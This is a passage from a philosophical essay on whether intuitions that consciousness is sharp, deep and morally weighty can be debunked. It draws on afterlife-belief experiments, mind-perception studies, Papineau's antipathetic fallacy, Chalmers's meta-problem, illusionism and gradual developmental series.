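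*Reading the Minds of the Dead*, a press release from the University of Arkansas, Bering's employer at the time, describes his experiment. Each of 84 people read a one-page story that ended with the main character's sudden death. They then answered questions about whether he was still thirsty, whether he could see the paramedics trying to revive him, and whether he still remembered things, loved anyone or wanted anything. A questionnaire then sorted the participants by their beliefs about the afterlife. One group, the "extinctivists", believed that consciousness ends completely at death.

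People were more willing to say that the man's thoughts and emotions continued than that his hunger or sight did, whatever they believed about the afterlife. Extinctivists and agnostics were more likely than the others to say that everything stopped, but they took twice as long to deny that thoughts and emotions continued as to deny the other states. Bering argues that they had to override a natural tendency to imagine themselves in the dead man's place.

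If he is right, people are slow to accept that the dead man has no thoughts at all because they can't imagine having none. This would be a real case of the process the debunker needs, in which people supposedly rule out a borderline state in the lobster because they can't imagine being in it.

There are more ordinary explanations for the delay. Bering cites a 1998 survey in which 82 per cent of Americans believed in life after death, so even a firm extinctivist, who believes that the mind ends at death, has often heard that it survives. He may also hesitate over "does he still love his wife?" just as an atheist hesitates to say at a funeral that the deceased is nowhere.

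It also isn't obvious in advance which states people can't imagine lacking. Bering's abstract lists desires among the states that people say continue, whereas the university's summary lists desire, along with exhaustion and sensation, as something that can subside. The theory needs a way to identify these states that doesn't depend on what people say about the dead. Otherwise, it could fit almost any pattern of answers.

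### The commonest answer is that everything stops

*Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2021) reported on six populations, including non-Western societies with diverse religious beliefs. As Bering had found, people judged knowledge and desires more likely to survive death than bodily states. But in every population, most people gave mostly answers that did not treat the mind as outlasting the body. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people are "intuitive materialists", whose default judgment is that mental states end when the body dies.

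In *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues ran a much larger study with 10,195 participants in 24 countries, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Participants read about Bill, whose grandmother used to walk in the park with him every week and cook his favourite food. After she dies, either a doctor tells Bill that she is dead or a priest tells him that she is with God. Participants answered yes or no to six questions about her.

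| Can she still... | Participants who said yes |
|---|---|
| be hungry? | 5% |
| have a functioning brain? | 11% |
| hear Bill's voice? | 33% |
| know his favourite food? | 42% |
| want to talk to him? | 42% |
| love him? | 59% |

In 19 of the 24 countries, the most common response was no to all six questions. The exceptions were China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore. Overall, 61 per cent of people said yes at least once, but most of them also said they believed at least somewhat in an afterlife, so their answers need no special explanation.

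Bering's theory is most interesting for people who reject an afterlife. About a quarter of the sample rejected one, and about 23 per cent of those people still said that at least one mental state continues after death. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, over half of Bering's extinctivists had said this about states such as emotions and knowledge. Differences between the questions may explain some of that gap, but the effect now looks much weaker than it did in 2002.

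Even the least religious participants were more likely to attribute mental states, such as love and knowledge, to the dead than bodily ones, such as hunger, by roughly 17 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the most religious. Religious belief therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the difference.

But a limit on imagination may not explain these answers. It is easy to imagine not knowing Bill's favourite food or not loving him. Silence is easy to imagine too, yet a third of participants said that his grandmother could hear his voice. Participants seem instead to have attributed the mental states that keep her relationship with Bill going. Bering could reply that his theory is about having no knowledge or emotion at all, which is much harder to imagine than lacking one piece of knowledge. That is fair, but the theory then needs a further step to explain why people attribute this particular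 love and memory to her.

Another possibility is that people think of knowledge as less bodily than hunger, so they expect it to outlast the body. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* describes experiments that favour this explanation. People judge psychological traits, especially knowledge and beliefs, to be the most likely to persist in the afterlife but the least likely to carry over to a replica of someone's body. Bering's theory doesn't predict this reversal, because lacking knowledge is no easier to imagine when the question is about a replica.

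People also seem to learn some of their beliefs about the minds of the dead. *Understanding mortality and the life of the ancestors* reports interviews with children and adults in a rural community in Madagascar where ancestral practices are widespread. From the age of eight, participants said that death ends most bodily and mental processes, but they were more likely to say that some mental processes continue when the story was about ancestral practices rather than the corpse. Adults did this more than children. If the belief came directly from an inability to imagine having no thoughts, there would be no obvious reason for it to grow with age.

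All this weakens the best experimental support for the idea that the limits of imagination determine what people believe about minds. The debunker can still say that death is an unusually easy case. People have seen corpses and know that a dead brain has stopped working, so they have plenty of reasons not to rely on their imagination. They have no comparable evidence about a borderline case such as a lobster, so the limits of imagination might matter more there, but none of these studies included a question about lobsters.

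### Two kinds of mind

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) offers the best-known data on whether people see a divide between beings that feel and beings that don't. Participants in an online survey compared characters in pairs, judging, for example, which of the two was more able to feel pain (Science News, *Two dimensions of mind perception*). The survey covered 18 mental capacities, and the characters included adults, animals, a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead person, a robot and God.

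Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together, and found two groups. The first, "experience", included hunger, fear, pain, rage and joy. The second, "agency", included self-control, planning, memory and thought. These two dimensions accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and experience alone accounted for 88 per cent.

People rated God high on agency but low on experience, so they evidently don't assume that anything intelligent also has feelings. This fits the idea that experience seems special to us. But the psychologists' "experience" is broader than phenomenal consciousness, since it also includes pride, embarrassment and having a personality. A creature with one faint, unpleasant sensation would be phenomenally conscious but would score low on most of the capacities they count as experience.

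The dead person scored low on both dimensions, whereas the fetus and the vegetative patient scored somewhere in the middle on experience. The Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) attributes these middle scores to disagreement about whether a fetus or a vegetative patient can experience anything, though people may instead regard them as borderline cases.

We can't tell from average ratings which explanation is right. Suppose ten people rate a fetus's capacity for pain from 1 to 5. If five are sure that it feels nothing and give it a 1, and the other five are sure that it feels a great deal and give it a 5, the average is 3, even though all ten believe in a sharp line. The average would also be 3 if everyone gave it a 3. They might then believe that the fetus is a borderline case, with no fact of the matter about whether it feels pain, but they might instead be unsure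 whether it does, or think that it definitely feels a little.

One of the two Grays on the team told the Harvard Gazette that seeing a character as having experience brings "a suite of inalienable rights". That sounds like the moral-weight claim, but we can't tell from it whether people grant rights because they see experience, see experience because they already want to grant rights, or do both because the character looks like a baby.

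### Companies and robots

A company can plan, remember and change its mind, but it has no body apart from those of its members. In 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural sentences about a corporation sounded. People found it natural to say that the company intended to release a product or believed that its profits would rise, but odd to say that it was feeling joy or pain. Knobe and Prinz took this as evidence that ordinary people distinguish feelings from other mental states, and are reluctant to attribute feelings to a group however cleverly it behaves.

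People's denial that companies feel pain may not show that the divide intuition is widespread. They may deny it for the same reason they deny that companies yawn. A company has nothing to wince with and no wound to protect, so someone who judged entirely by behaviour would also find it odd to say that a company is in pain.

Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery raised a more basic doubt in 2010. They described a simple robot that picks out a red box when told to, and lets go of a box and moves away after getting an electric shock. They asked people whether the robot saw red and whether it felt pain. Philosophers tended to say no to both, while other people tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain.

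Philosophers would find this combination strange, because seeing red and feeling pain are the two stock examples of phenomenal consciousness, and a being with no inner life should have neither. If ordinary people separate them, perhaps they don't group mental states by whether there is something it is like to be in them. Sytsma and Machery suggested that people care more about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. According to Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, the leading interpretation of the experiments in this field is that people without academic knowledge of consciousness don't notice its phenomenal aspect.

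If that interpretation is right, defenders of the divide can't say that everyone feels it, because many people may lack the concept needed to draw it where philosophers do. Debunkers also can't explain the sense of a divide by a process that works the same way in everyone, unless they add that people notice the result only after studying some philosophy. The sense of a deep divide might then owe something to philosophical education.

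David Chalmers has a good reply to Sytsma and Machery, which Joseph Gough reports in a note in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status* (2024). Words like "see" have a functional reading as well as a phenomenal one. We say that an automatic door sees us coming without thinking that it has an inner life. People who say that the robot saw red may mean only that it detected the red box, while "pain" more often makes them think of how something feels. On this view, people have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, but the question about red didn't prompt them to use it.

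When Graziano and Christian asked 202 members of the public what consciousness is, 89 per cent described it as something receptive, which included possessing or knowing things. Their answers don't settle this either, because a robot can know where the red box is, at least in the sense in which an automatic door can see.

### Caring as part of seeing a mind

Gough suggests that "pain" and "see" might work differently because pain matters more morally. Talking about pain is therefore more likely to engage our empathy, and empathy may be how we come to think of a thing as having an inner life.

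In 2006, Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack proposed the phenomenal stance, which means regarding something as having experiences. They were adding to three stances described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which a chess computer can illustrate. An engineer looking for a loose wire takes the physical stance, treating the computer as a physical object. Someone who presses "new game" and expects the pieces to reset takes the design stance, relying on how the computer was designed to work. A player who thinks the computer wants to trap his bishop takes the intentional stance, treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. Robbins and Jack point out that he can do this without thinking that the computer feels anything.

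Taking the phenomenal stance means treating something as having experiences. Gough explains that treating a creature as sad in this way requires some felt appreciation of sadness and the emotional response that normally goes with it, not just saying "it is sad". Another creature's distress is therefore distressing to watch. Robbins and Jack argue, mainly from neuroscience, that this capacity is separate from the capacity to attribute beliefs and goals. Their distinction fits the way people think of companies as having plans but not feeling pain, and of God as acting but not getting hungry. Gough doubts whether Robbins and Jack are measuring phenomenal consciousness in the philosophers' sense.

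In the earlier explanation of moral concern, we first imagine the lobster's experience and then come to care about it. In the phenomenal stance, concern is already part of treating the lobster as something that feels. Someone who felt no concern for it might say it was in pain, but she wouldn't see it as in pain in the full sense.

This could explain much of the moral-weight claim. A gardener who calls a plant a weed only if she wants it gone will find that all her weeds are unwelcome, but she won't have learned anything about the plants. Similarly, if we see experience only in beings that already move us, every being with experience will seem to matter and beings without it won't, whether or not consciousness has any moral importance of its own.

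Gough defends what he calls the moral option rather than using the phenomenal stance to debunk anything. On this view, the link between moral status and consciousness is real, and moral status is part of what determines whether a being is conscious. Moral status might be among the facts that make a creature conscious, or moral facts might only explain why certain non-moral criteria are the criteria for consciousness. He illustrates the second possibility with teapots, which count as teapots because of their shape and resistance to heat, although those features count because people make tea.

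Gough's main argument is about fish. He says that scientists on both sides of the debate about fish pain largely agree that an injured fish has a state that helps it avoid damage, changes its later behaviour and responds to painkillers. They disagree about how much like a human a fish must be before that state counts as pain. Some scientists say that their criteria reflect the function of pain, which is to avoid damage. But they also ask whether an injured fish will accept a disadvantage to reach a painkiller, which does nothing to prevent damage. Gough thinks this question makes sense only if they are really asking whether the state is bad for the fish, and therefore morally significant.

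There is a simpler explanation of why scientists ask it. Human pain is unpleasant, and people go to some trouble to relieve it. A fish that gives something up to reach a painkiller therefore shows one of the usual signs of an unpleasant feeling. We can use that sign without supposing that moral facts help decide whether the feeling exists, just as we can use a limp as a sign of a sprained ankle.

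The philosophical zombie is another difficulty for Gough, who has to explain why something that behaves exactly as we do doesn't deserve our empathy. The natural answer is that it has no experiences, but he can't easily give it, because on his view deserving empathy is part of what it takes to have them. He replies that when a philosopher stipulates that a zombie isn't conscious, she is in effect telling us not to empathise with it. We can follow that instruction, but this doesn't show that such a creature could exist. This is a neat account of what readers do with the thought experiment, and a debunker could accept it without accepting the moral option.

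Gough also applies his view to the sharpness claim. Many people feel that moral concepts have no borderline cases, so if consciousness partly depends on moral status, it will seem sharp too. He admits that some philosophers think moral concepts can be vague, but says people's feeling that they aren't would be enough to explain the intuition about consciousness.

Perhaps people sense a deep divide between conscious and non-conscious beings because action is often all-or-nothing. A cook either puts the lobster in the pot or doesn't. But taking an umbrella is also all-or-nothing, and that doesn't convince anyone that there is a sharp line between drizzle and rain.

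### Caring and attributing experience can come apart

If concern were the main reason we see experience in things, we would expect the two to go together much more reliably than they do. Gough thinks people in comas have moral status without being conscious, and that rainforests may too. Most people who want to save a rainforest don't think it feels anything. Conversely, people swat wasps they believe can feel pain.

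Robbins and Jack could say that someone who swats a wasp attributes pain to it without taking the full phenomenal stance. This protects their account, but if people can attribute pain without concern, then concern isn't needed for the belief that a being is conscious, which is the belief the divide intuition is about.

According to Gough, the philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks we can explain away the intuition that many animals are conscious as a by-product of imagining ourselves in their states. But he thinks sympathy doesn't need imagination, since we can understand from the outside that a creature is suffering and want to help. He therefore accepts something like the debunker's account of how we attribute consciousness to animals but rejects the connection with moral concern.

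The answers about Bill's grandmother are a small piece of evidence on this question, although Hoogeveen and colleagues didn't design their study to test it. If caring about her led people to attribute experiences to her in general, they should have attributed hunger as well as love, since her hunger would give us a strong reason for concern. Only 5 per cent said she could be hungry. But people may have been choosing comforting answers, or thinking that hunger requires a stomach.

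The experiments above leave open whether concern for a creature causes people to attribute experience to it or the reverse, because none of them changes only how much people care about the creature. A test that did so could give two groups the same description of an imaginary animal's nerves and behaviour, then tell one group that villagers keep the animal as a pet and the other that they trap it as a pest. If the first group rated the animal as more capable of pain, concern would probably be part of the reason. The researchers would have to make sure that the story about pets didn't also suggest that the animal was cleverer or more expressive.

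### Nobody asked about borderline cases

These experiments also provide almost no evidence for or against the sharpness claim. Hoogeveen and colleagues required a yes or no answer, so participants who thought it indeterminate whether the grandmother still loved Bill could not say so. Gray and colleagues allowed intermediate ratings, but those could mean several different things.

A direct study would have to offer at least four answers about a creature such as a lobster: it is definitely conscious, it definitely isn't, there is a fact about it that we don't know, or there is no fact because it falls in between. Researchers would have to explain the difference between the last two with a familiar example, such as baldness. They should also ask the same people whether a virus is alive. If people said that the virus fell in between but that the lobster couldn't, this would be good evidence that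 they think consciousness is special. If they said that neither could fall in between, they might just dislike vague answers.

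## A complete description of a brain that seems to leave feeling out

A patient feels the dentist's drill because the anaesthetic hasn't worked. Suppose neuroscientists later give her a complete description of her nervous system at that moment. It lists every cell that fired, what each firing caused, and how all this made her grip the chair and swear. She reads it all and thinks it leaves out how the pain felt.

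If she is right, feeling is an extra ingredient, and beings that have it differ in kind from beings that lack it. A list of the objects in a garden also leaves out their shadows, but anyone who knows where the objects and the sun are can work out where the shadows fall. The hurt doesn't seem to follow from the facts about neurons in this way, so it seems to be something basic. Her reaction therefore supports the depth claim, whereas the failure to imagine a borderline lobster mainly supported the sharpness claim.

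Balog's *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem* begins with a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein about the feeling of an unbridgeable gulf between consciousness and brain processes. He says the feeling comes with "slight giddiness", as when we perform a piece of logical sleight of hand. Anyone who wants to debunk the feeling has to explain what the sleight of hand is.

### Two ways of thinking about one pain

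We use a phenomenal concept when we think of an experience in terms of how it feels. The patient uses one when she thinks "that horrible feeling", and a scientific concept when she reads about her neurons. If physicalism is true, both concepts can pick out the same state. According to *No way in to Moggy's mind*, a review of David Papineau's *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), Papineau holds that pains are neural firings in the same way that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens.

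But once people learn that Twain was Clemens, they stop thinking that there were two men. Many who accept that pain is a brain state still feel that there must be two things. Papineau calls this feeling the intuition of distinctness. He first offered an explanation of it in *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), and developed it in the 2002 book:

1. When the patient thinks of her pain through a phenomenal concept, she revives something a little like the pain.
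2. When she thinks of neurons firing, she revives nothing of the kind.
3. So the thought about neurons seems to leave the pain out.
4. She concludes that the two thoughts are about different things.

The third step is true in the sense that the thought about neurons doesn't contain anything like a pain. But a thought can be about something without containing it, just as a thought about a waterfall contains no water.

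A paint shop might identify a shade of blue with a colour card, which has a patch of the paint on it, or with a mixing recipe, which lists the pigments in black ink. A customer who objects that the recipe can't be for blue, because nothing on it is blue, has confused what the recipe looks like with what it is a recipe for. Philosophers call this a use-mention error, because the card uses the colour to mention it, while the recipe mentions the colour without using it.

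Papineau calls the mistake about pain the "antipathetic fallacy". John Ruskin used the term "pathetic fallacy" for poets' habit of attributing feelings to clouds and rivers, which have none. Papineau thinks we make the opposite mistake about brains, by failing to recognise feelings that are there.

The shop can convince the customer by mixing a tin and painting a patch next to the one on the card. Neuroscientists have no equally good way to convince the patient. They can show her that her pain and a certain pattern of neural firing always occur together, but a dualist expects that too.

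Papineau says that the intuition of distinctness comes before any philosophy and makes the standard arguments against materialism seem more plausible than they are. Someone who already feels that pain and neurons are two things will readily grant that a zombie could have the neurons without the pain. If Papineau is right, the zombie argument depends on this feeling and can't independently support it. In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* (2010), he also argues that science seems to leave the link between mind and brain mysterious only because we can't stop thinking about them as dualists do.

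### Why don't we feel it about everything?

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) ranks the antipathetic fallacy among the least promising explanations. He thinks it is uncharitable to philosophers, who usually avoid use-mention errors quite easily. This objection seems weaker than it sounds, because the sense that neurons leave out the pain might persist in someone who knows about the fallacy, just as people can still see one line as longer after measuring two and finding them equal.

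Sundström (2008), in *Papineau on the problem of consciousness*, raises an objection that is harder to answer, arguing that the account predicts an intuition of distinctness where nobody has one. The word "pain" may revive a slight ache, and the words "my brother's least favourite state" don't, so on this account the two ought to seem distinct. But we readily accept the claim that pain is my brother's least favourite state.

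A defender could say that we can't learn what the state is from the description of the brother's dislikes, so we readily assume it is pain, whereas the neuroscientists seem to describe exactly what the state is, and it doesn't seem to be pain. That may well be right, but then the revived ache can't be the whole explanation, because we also need to know why a description of neurons seems to be about something other than the feeling.

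Sundström adds that physicalism arguably puzzles us even where Papineau's account predicts that it won't. For instance, a man might wonder how brain activity could be whatever his great-aunt felt on her wedding day, even though he has no idea what she felt and so can hardly be reviving the feeling.

In *Papineau’s Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*, Robinson proposes a different explanation that is compatible with dualism and doesn't require anybody to reason badly. Papineau says in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) that he has become open to a range of explanations besides the fallacy. He listed five candidates in 2011 and six in 2019.

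The debunker needs some explanation on which we would have the intuition even if pain were a brain state, but it doesn't have to be Papineau's original one. Six candidate explanations cast some doubt on the intuition, but less than one confirmed explanation would. Similarly, someone who hears six theories about why a fuel gauge might be stuck should trust the gauge less, but not as little as if a mechanic had found the fault.

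### Why pain and neurons seem to come apart

Things can seem distinct even if they never occur separately. The thought that a pain and its neural activity are such that either could have occurred without the other goes further. The philosopher Saul Kripke used this thought in the early 1970s to argue against type materialism, the view that each type of mental state is identical with some type of physical state.

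Kripke compared pain with heat. If heat is molecular motion, there couldn't have been heat without molecular motion. When we seem to imagine heat without it, we are really imagining something else that gives people the sensation of heat. We can't say the same when we imagine pain without neurons firing, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain could exist without neurons firing, and so that pain isn't the firing of neurons.

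Hill (1997), in *Imaginability, Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, defends type materialism for states like pain by giving a different explanation of why pain and brain states seem separable. He builds on Nagel's footnote, arguing that we imagine a pain and a brain state in two separate ways, so they would seem separable even if they were identical. Their seeming separable is therefore poor evidence that one can exist without the other.

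Doggett and Stoljar raise the worry that facts about the psychology of imagination can't explain why an appearance stops being evidence. The jammed gauge example suggests that facts about what causes an appearance sometimes can. Hill does need to claim that we would imagine the same thing if pain and brain state were identical, as well as explain how we imagine it now. That claim is plausible because we don't check whether the two acts of imagination concern the same state before combining them.

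But the independence of the two acts can't fully explain why consciousness seems special. Chalmers points out that our concepts of belief are also independent of our physical concepts. Nobody can tell from a description of neurons that someone believes Paris is in France, but the belief doesn't seem to be a mysterious addition to the brain the way pain does. The independence of our concepts doesn't explain why pain seems to have a quality of its own.

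Someone can accept that the appearance is an illusion without thinking that consciousness reduces to something physical. Nagel (1998), in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, says that the apparent contingency of the link between mind and body must be an illusion, but he rejects the usual reductionist accounts. If Hill is right, Kripke's argument fails, but that doesn't show that pain is a brain state.

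### The meta-problem

Hill and Papineau each tried to explain one or two puzzling intuitions, while Chalmers proposed studying all of them together. His "hard problem" of consciousness is to explain why physical processes in the brain give rise to experience at all, and his "meta-problem" is to explain why we think there is a hard problem.

The meta-problem is easier in principle because it concerns what people say and judge, which the cognitive sciences know how to study. He adds that the explanation must not mention consciousness. If we said that consciousness seems puzzling because it is puzzling and we have noticed, we would have to explain consciousness first.

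Chalmers thinks the central intuitions come in four kinds:

- Explanatory: the facts about the brain don't explain experience.
- Metaphysical: consciousness is not physical, or is somehow fundamental or simple.
- Knowledge: someone who has never seen red doesn't know what seeing red is like, however much she knows about brains.
- Modal: there could be a zombie, or a person who sees green where others see red.

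The claim that the divide is deep belongs with the metaphysical intuitions about consciousness. Chalmers treats the intuition that consciousness has special value as related to the central intuitions, but not one of them, so even a full solution to the meta-problem might not explain the claim that the divide carries moral weight.

It isn't clear how many people have the central intuitions. Chalmers cites a 2018 study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo in which people judged phenomena tied to subjective experience to be relatively hard for science to explain. But the experiments on whether robots and companies can feel pain mostly concerned which things are conscious, and Chalmers says surprisingly little research has dealt with why consciousness seems puzzling.

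His own tentative solution starts with the design of a robot. Suppose the robot sees a red square. A long chain of causes connects the square to the robot's camera and then its circuits. The robot needs to keep track of what it is seeing, but modeling the whole chain would be wasteful. So its designers give it a simple model of itself, in which it stands in a basic relation, "awareness", to a basic quality, "red". If we ask how it knows that it is aware of red, it has no further reason to give. If we ask whether its awareness is just electrical activity, it finds nothing about electricity in its model.

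The robot might then report that its awareness doesn't seem to be electrical. Chalmers points out that this doesn't explain why awareness would seem non-physical, because failing to seem physical is not the same as seeming non-physical. He discusses David Armstrong's comparison with a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head and she looks headless to the audience. A person whose head is hidden behind someone else doesn't usually look headless, so the illusion needs a further cause. So does the sense that consciousness is more than physical.

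The best candidate may be what Chalmers calls the sense of revelation, the feeling that introspection shows us the full nature of an experience. If the patient in the dentist's chair thinks she has learned everything that pain is by feeling it, and she noticed no neurons, she will conclude that neurons are no part of it. This would explain the depth claim fairly well. But we would still need to know why we have the sense of revelation, and Chalmers doesn't claim to know. He says his account is in some respects closer to a fuller statement of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

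Chalmers describes a simple program that Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris built around a theorem prover. Its reports about its own states shared some of the structure of human reports about consciousness. Most people would deny that such a simple program is conscious, so it provides a little evidence that something can produce reports of this kind without being conscious. However, the programmers chose its principles with these reports in mind, and producing reports with a similar structure is much less than being puzzled about consciousness.

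### From an explanation to an illusion

If someone solved the meta-problem, we could explain everything people say about consciousness without mentioning consciousness itself. That might seem to show that consciousness doesn't exist. Chalmers, who is not an illusionist, set out two arguments for this conclusion in 2018 and returned to the subject in *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020).

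The first argument says that if we can explain our beliefs about consciousness independently of consciousness, those beliefs aren't justified. The second is about coincidence:

1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, and the intuitions are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. It is not a coincidence.
4. So the intuitions are not correct.

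This goes further than the fuel gauge argument, which left open how much petrol was in the tank, because the third premise rules out our being right by luck. Someone who doubted that premise could still accept that we have lost our reason to trust the intuitions.

Chalmers has two replies that apply only to the first argument. He thinks that consciousness is part of a belief about consciousness, much as the patch of paint is part of the colour card. So an explanation that omits consciousness might cover what the patient says about her pain, but it wouldn't fully explain what she believes about it. He also thinks that her acquaintance with her pain, not the causal history of her belief, justifies the belief.

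His third reply, which applies to both arguments, concerns the word "independent". A physicist could explain someone's belief in a table by describing particles without mentioning tables. But the table consists of those particles, so it isn't a coincidence that the belief is true. Similarly, consciousness might carry out the processes that an explanation of our intuitions describes only abstractly. Chalmers calls this view realizationism and thinks it is the most promising option for both physicalists and their opponents.

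This reply leaves him with some discomfort. If something other than consciousness could have carried out the same processes, we seem lucky that it didn't. Hedda Hassel Mørch's "phenomenal powers" view might help. On a strong version, only conscious states could play certain causal roles, so no luck is involved. In *Consciousness & Coincidence*, Adam Pautz questions whether the mere possibility that the processes could occur without consciousness makes us lucky. The comparison with tables supports his doubt. A convincing enough hallucination could give someone the same beliefs about tables, but this doesn't make it a coincidence that her actual beliefs are true.

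### Can we be wrong about being in pain?

Chalmers also argues directly against strong illusionism, the view that there is no consciousness at all. People sometimes feel pain. If strong illusionism is true, nobody does. So strong illusionism is false. He grants that illusionists can predict how obvious the first premise will seem to him. But he says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds this obvious.

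In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness* (2019), Keith Frankish, a leading illusionist, thinks this leaves open what could justify our continued confidence in consciousness once someone has explained away all our intuitions about it. He thinks any answer would need substantial metaphysical assumptions, and that it is far less extravagant to accept that explaining the intuitions was the whole problem. In *How can you be so sure?* (2022), François Kammerer grants that it seems obvious that we have experiences, but argues that Chalmers's premise can't have the kind of support the argument requires.

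Some realists, philosophers who hold that consciousness is real, reply that introspection gives us infallible knowledge of our experiences. *The Realist Dilemma* (Beghetto, 2024) argues that Anna Giustina's version of this reply doesn't rule out illusionism. Either her notion of infallibility leaves illusionism a coherent possibility, or it is so demanding that we can no longer be confident that introspection is infallible. Balog, however, argues against strong illusionism a priori, that is, without relying on scientific findings.

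We may not be able to settle the dispute by explaining more of what people say. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, argues that each of the main views can explain in its own way why consciousness puzzles us, and that we can't tell which explanation is right. This helps the debunker somewhat, because if every view predicts our puzzlement, the puzzlement supports none of them. But then she can't claim to have shown that her own explanation is right.

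Strong illusionism asks us to give up much more than the depth claim. The patient might be unsure whether her pain is something over and above her neurons, but she would need an extraordinarily good argument to doubt that the drill hurt. An argument whose key premise is that our intuitions can't be right by coincidence doesn't seem good enough.

### Stopping at the depth claim

A physicalist who wants to debunk the depth claim but keep the belief that she is conscious can give a principled reason for treating the two differently. Suppose that pain is a certain brain state. An explanation of why the patient believes she is in pain will include that brain state, and therefore her pain, even if it never uses the word "pain". Her belief depends on the pain just as a belief about a table depends on the table. But if Papineau or Chalmers is roughly right about where our intuitions come from, the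 patient would also believe that her pain was more than a brain state even if it wasn't, so only this second belief loses its support.

In some less controversial cases, we are wrong about what an experience is like but right that we are having one. Chalmers accepts that our visual experience seems detailed right out to the edges, and that this is an illusion. Someone who discovers that she can't read a playing card held at the edge of her vision should conclude that her visual experience is less detailed than she thought, not that she has none.

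People may resist this because they treat their certainty that they are conscious as certainty that consciousness is deep. *No ghost in the machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out this reasoning without fully endorsing it. The argument is that I know I am conscious more surely than I know anything else, and I can't be mistaken about it, so the fact that I am conscious must be a deep one and not a matter of language or theory. But certainty that something exists doesn't tell us how fundamental it is. The inference would work if introspection revealed the full nature of experience, which physicalists deny.

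A physicalist still has to identify consciousness with the right brain state. Chalmers argues that the mechanism underlying consciousness should also play a central part in explaining our judgements about it. He doubts that integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on how much information a system integrates, meets this requirement. On this theory, a simulation could make exactly the same reports as a conscious system while integrating no information. Integrated information would then seem to contribute nothing essential to the reports, and it would again seem a coincidence that our reports of being conscious are correct. So physicalists are better placed to keep the belief that we are conscious if they identify consciousness with something that helps produce that belief.

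Chalmers thinks physicalists face a bigger problem than this. He has written that if he were a materialist, he would be an illusionist. One of his reasons is that the hard problem doesn't depend on consciousness seeming non-physical. We can give up that idea and still ask why there is something it is like to have a brain in a certain state. He concludes that an illusionist who wants to dissolve the hard problem must deny that there is anything it is like.

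This needn't worry someone who only wants to debunk the claim that the divide is deep. She can admit that the link between pain and neurons baffles her, because a thing can be hard to explain without being fundamental. Papineau would go further and say that if pain is the brain state, there is no link to explain, just as it makes no sense to ask why Twain was always in the same room as Clemens.

Chalmers's other reason is that phenomenal concepts are meant to pick out basic, irreducible properties. If the brain has no such properties, he says, the natural conclusion for an illusionist is that these concepts pick out nothing, and so nobody is phenomenally conscious. When people stopped believing in magic, they concluded that there were no witches, but when they stopped believing that stars were fixed to a revolving sphere, they concluded that they had been wrong about stars. The question is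 which kind of conclusion we should draw about consciousness.

In *Against Illusionism* (2016), Jesse Prinz argues that phenomenal qualities are real and identical with physical or functional states. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024), Kammerer thinks that any plausible physicalist theory must admit some illusion about what consciousness is like, and notes that on some views the difference between weak and strong illusionism is then merely verbal. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024), Frankish holds that even his own view does not undermine our ethical attitudes.

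The comparison with stars seems better to me. People learn the word "pain" from burns and grazed knees, long before they have any theory about whether pain is basic, and they would keep using it for the same states if they gave up that theory. But this is partly a judgement about how to use a word. A weak and a strong illusionist could agree that the neuroscientists' description is correct and complete, and still disagree about whether the patient was in pain. If their disagreement is only about words, then the behaviourist's answer about the wriggling creature, which Parfit found incredible, was not so far from the truth.

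## A gradual series from unfeeling to feeling

Someone who no longer trusts the feeling that every being is either definitely conscious or definitely not can still look for an argument for that view. The argument will help only if it doesn't depend on the feeling. In particular, it can't rest on our failure to imagine being a borderline creature, because we might fail at that whether or not such creatures exist.

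Many of the arguments on both sides concern what happens in a gradual series.

### From egg to newborn in a thousand steps

A human pregnancy lasts about 266 days from fertilisation. If we examined one foetus a thousand times at equal intervals, a little over six hours apart, and learned every physical fact about it each time, we would find very little change between one examination and the next. Yet most people believe that the fertilised egg feels nothing and the newborn baby feels something.

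Suppose we examine a developing foetus every six hours, and each time it is either definitely conscious or definitely not. Then at one examination it is conscious for the first time, although six hours earlier it was almost exactly the same and had never felt anything. We can shorten the interval until the difference between one examination and the next is a few molecules. Evolution provides a longer series of the same kind, in which each animal is almost exactly like its mother.

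Schwitzgebel lists four things we might say about such a series:

- Consciousness starts abruptly, at one exact step.
- There is a borderline zone, in which the foetus is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.
- The egg was already conscious, because everything is.
- The newborn isn't conscious, because nothing is.

He thinks that people who choose either of the last two usually face the choice between the first two later. A panpsychist who believes that single electrons are conscious still has to say whether every pair of electrons, or every scattered collection of particles, is another conscious being. If she says no, the line between the conscious collections and the rest will be either sharp or blurred. Someone who denies that anything is phenomenally conscious will still want a word for whatever distinguishes waking people from people in dreamless sleep, and will have to say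 whether the boundary of what that word covers is sharp or blurred.

Consciousness could still begin abruptly somewhere in a gradual series. In a row of a thousand coins that starts at four grams and goes up by two milligrams per coin, neighbouring coins weigh almost the same, yet each coin either definitely weighs more than five grams or definitely doesn't. To conclude that some beings in the series are borderline cases of consciousness, we must also claim that being conscious is like being bald, which depends on having few enough hairs but has no exact cutoff.

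### Looking for an abrupt start

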